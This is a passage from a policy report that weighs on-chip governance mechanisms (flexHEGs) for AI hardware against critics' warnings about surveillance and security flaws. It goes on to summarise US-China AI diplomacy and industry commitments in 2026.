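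He argues that the risks would be too great. At the least, the device would be a "government-mandated security vulnerability" in all the most advanced AI hardware. At worst, it would be a backdoor through which the government could watch all AI computing on those chips. He cites as a precedent China's infiltration of American telecommunications networks, which relied at least partly on access that US law had required for police wiretaps.

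The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law gives the older example of the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in the 1990s to provide a way into encrypted communications. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T revealed a major flaw in the design, and only one commercial phone included the chip. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that critics compare location checks to the Clipper chip, while advocates reply that ordinary devices such as iPhones can already verify their location. That reply is weaker for joint control, since a phone's owner can switch off its location services.

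Ball also expects controls to drive some AI work underground. People can already run sophisticated models on consumer hardware and can increasingly train modest ones across scattered machines. He thinks on-chip controls would also give foreign rivals more incentive to develop their own chips, and that once they did, the controls would no longer work as a tool of foreign policy.

Supporters of flexHEGs offer several answers to the fear of surveillance. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point to the open design, joint approval of updates, and local checks whose results are not sent to anyone. Aarne and Petrie would put the enforcement features only in specialised AI chips, not in people's phones or computers. They add that governments will probably impose some oversight anyway if they come to believe that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and that flexHEGs could make this oversight more private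 and give more countries a say in it.

The worst case Ball describes is one government misusing the device, and these safeguards would make that much harder. He was writing about a domestic mechanism under American control, not one that needs other governments' approval.

His first complaint, about a mandated vulnerability, is harder to answer. The chip would still contain an extra component able to inspect or block its work, no matter how many governments had to sign an update. An attacker who found a flaw in that component wouldn't need any signatures. NVIDIA argues that designers should layer safeguards so that no single vulnerability can compromise or shut down a system.

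Joint approval could delay security fixes. Suppose researchers find a flaw and all five approvers must sign the firmware that fixes it. A government that was secretly exploiting the flaw could refuse to sign, perhaps claiming it needed more time for tests. Approvers could agree to a lower threshold for urgent security fixes, but someone would have to check that a file described as a fix didn't also change the rules.

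Ball also has doubts about international agreements. He sees no current path to global governance of AI and thinks each country has the right to decide how to use the technology, within very wide limits. He asks how anyone could police those limits without global surveillance. FlexHEGs are an attempt to do so, but nobody has yet built one that rival states would trust. In the meantime, Ball favours developing governance within the United States that other countries could adopt later.

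### Official positions in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments began to discuss AI more formally in 2026. In May, after Trump's state visit to China, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

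Later that week the two governments announced a dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, in which the governments say the dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", while Beijing calls it AI.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the plans contained no commitment to slow AI development.

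Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this, so neither side has an agreed text to hold the other to. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent also said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

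Trump's public statements suggest he would reject joint control of American chips. At the time of the Shenzhen meeting, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A ruleset that needed foreign signatures would almost certainly count as such regulation. China's government has been more willing to talk about keeping AI under human control, but none of these accounts describes an offer to put its own chips under a shared approval system.

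The main American commitment that year was the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on September 29. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these measures would give another government a say over a company's chips.

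Some AI companies have called for more coordination than the accord provides. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators without waiting for others. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Global cooperation could later include chip controls, but outside evaluators can start without new hardware or foreign approval.

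As of early December 2026, no government appears to have publicly proposed joint control of AI chips. The American and Chinese governments have so far agreed to talk about testing and to warn each other about incidents. If they agreed on common tests, they would eventually need a way to confirm that each side was running them, and chips that only provide evidence could help. The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the December G20 summit in Miami.
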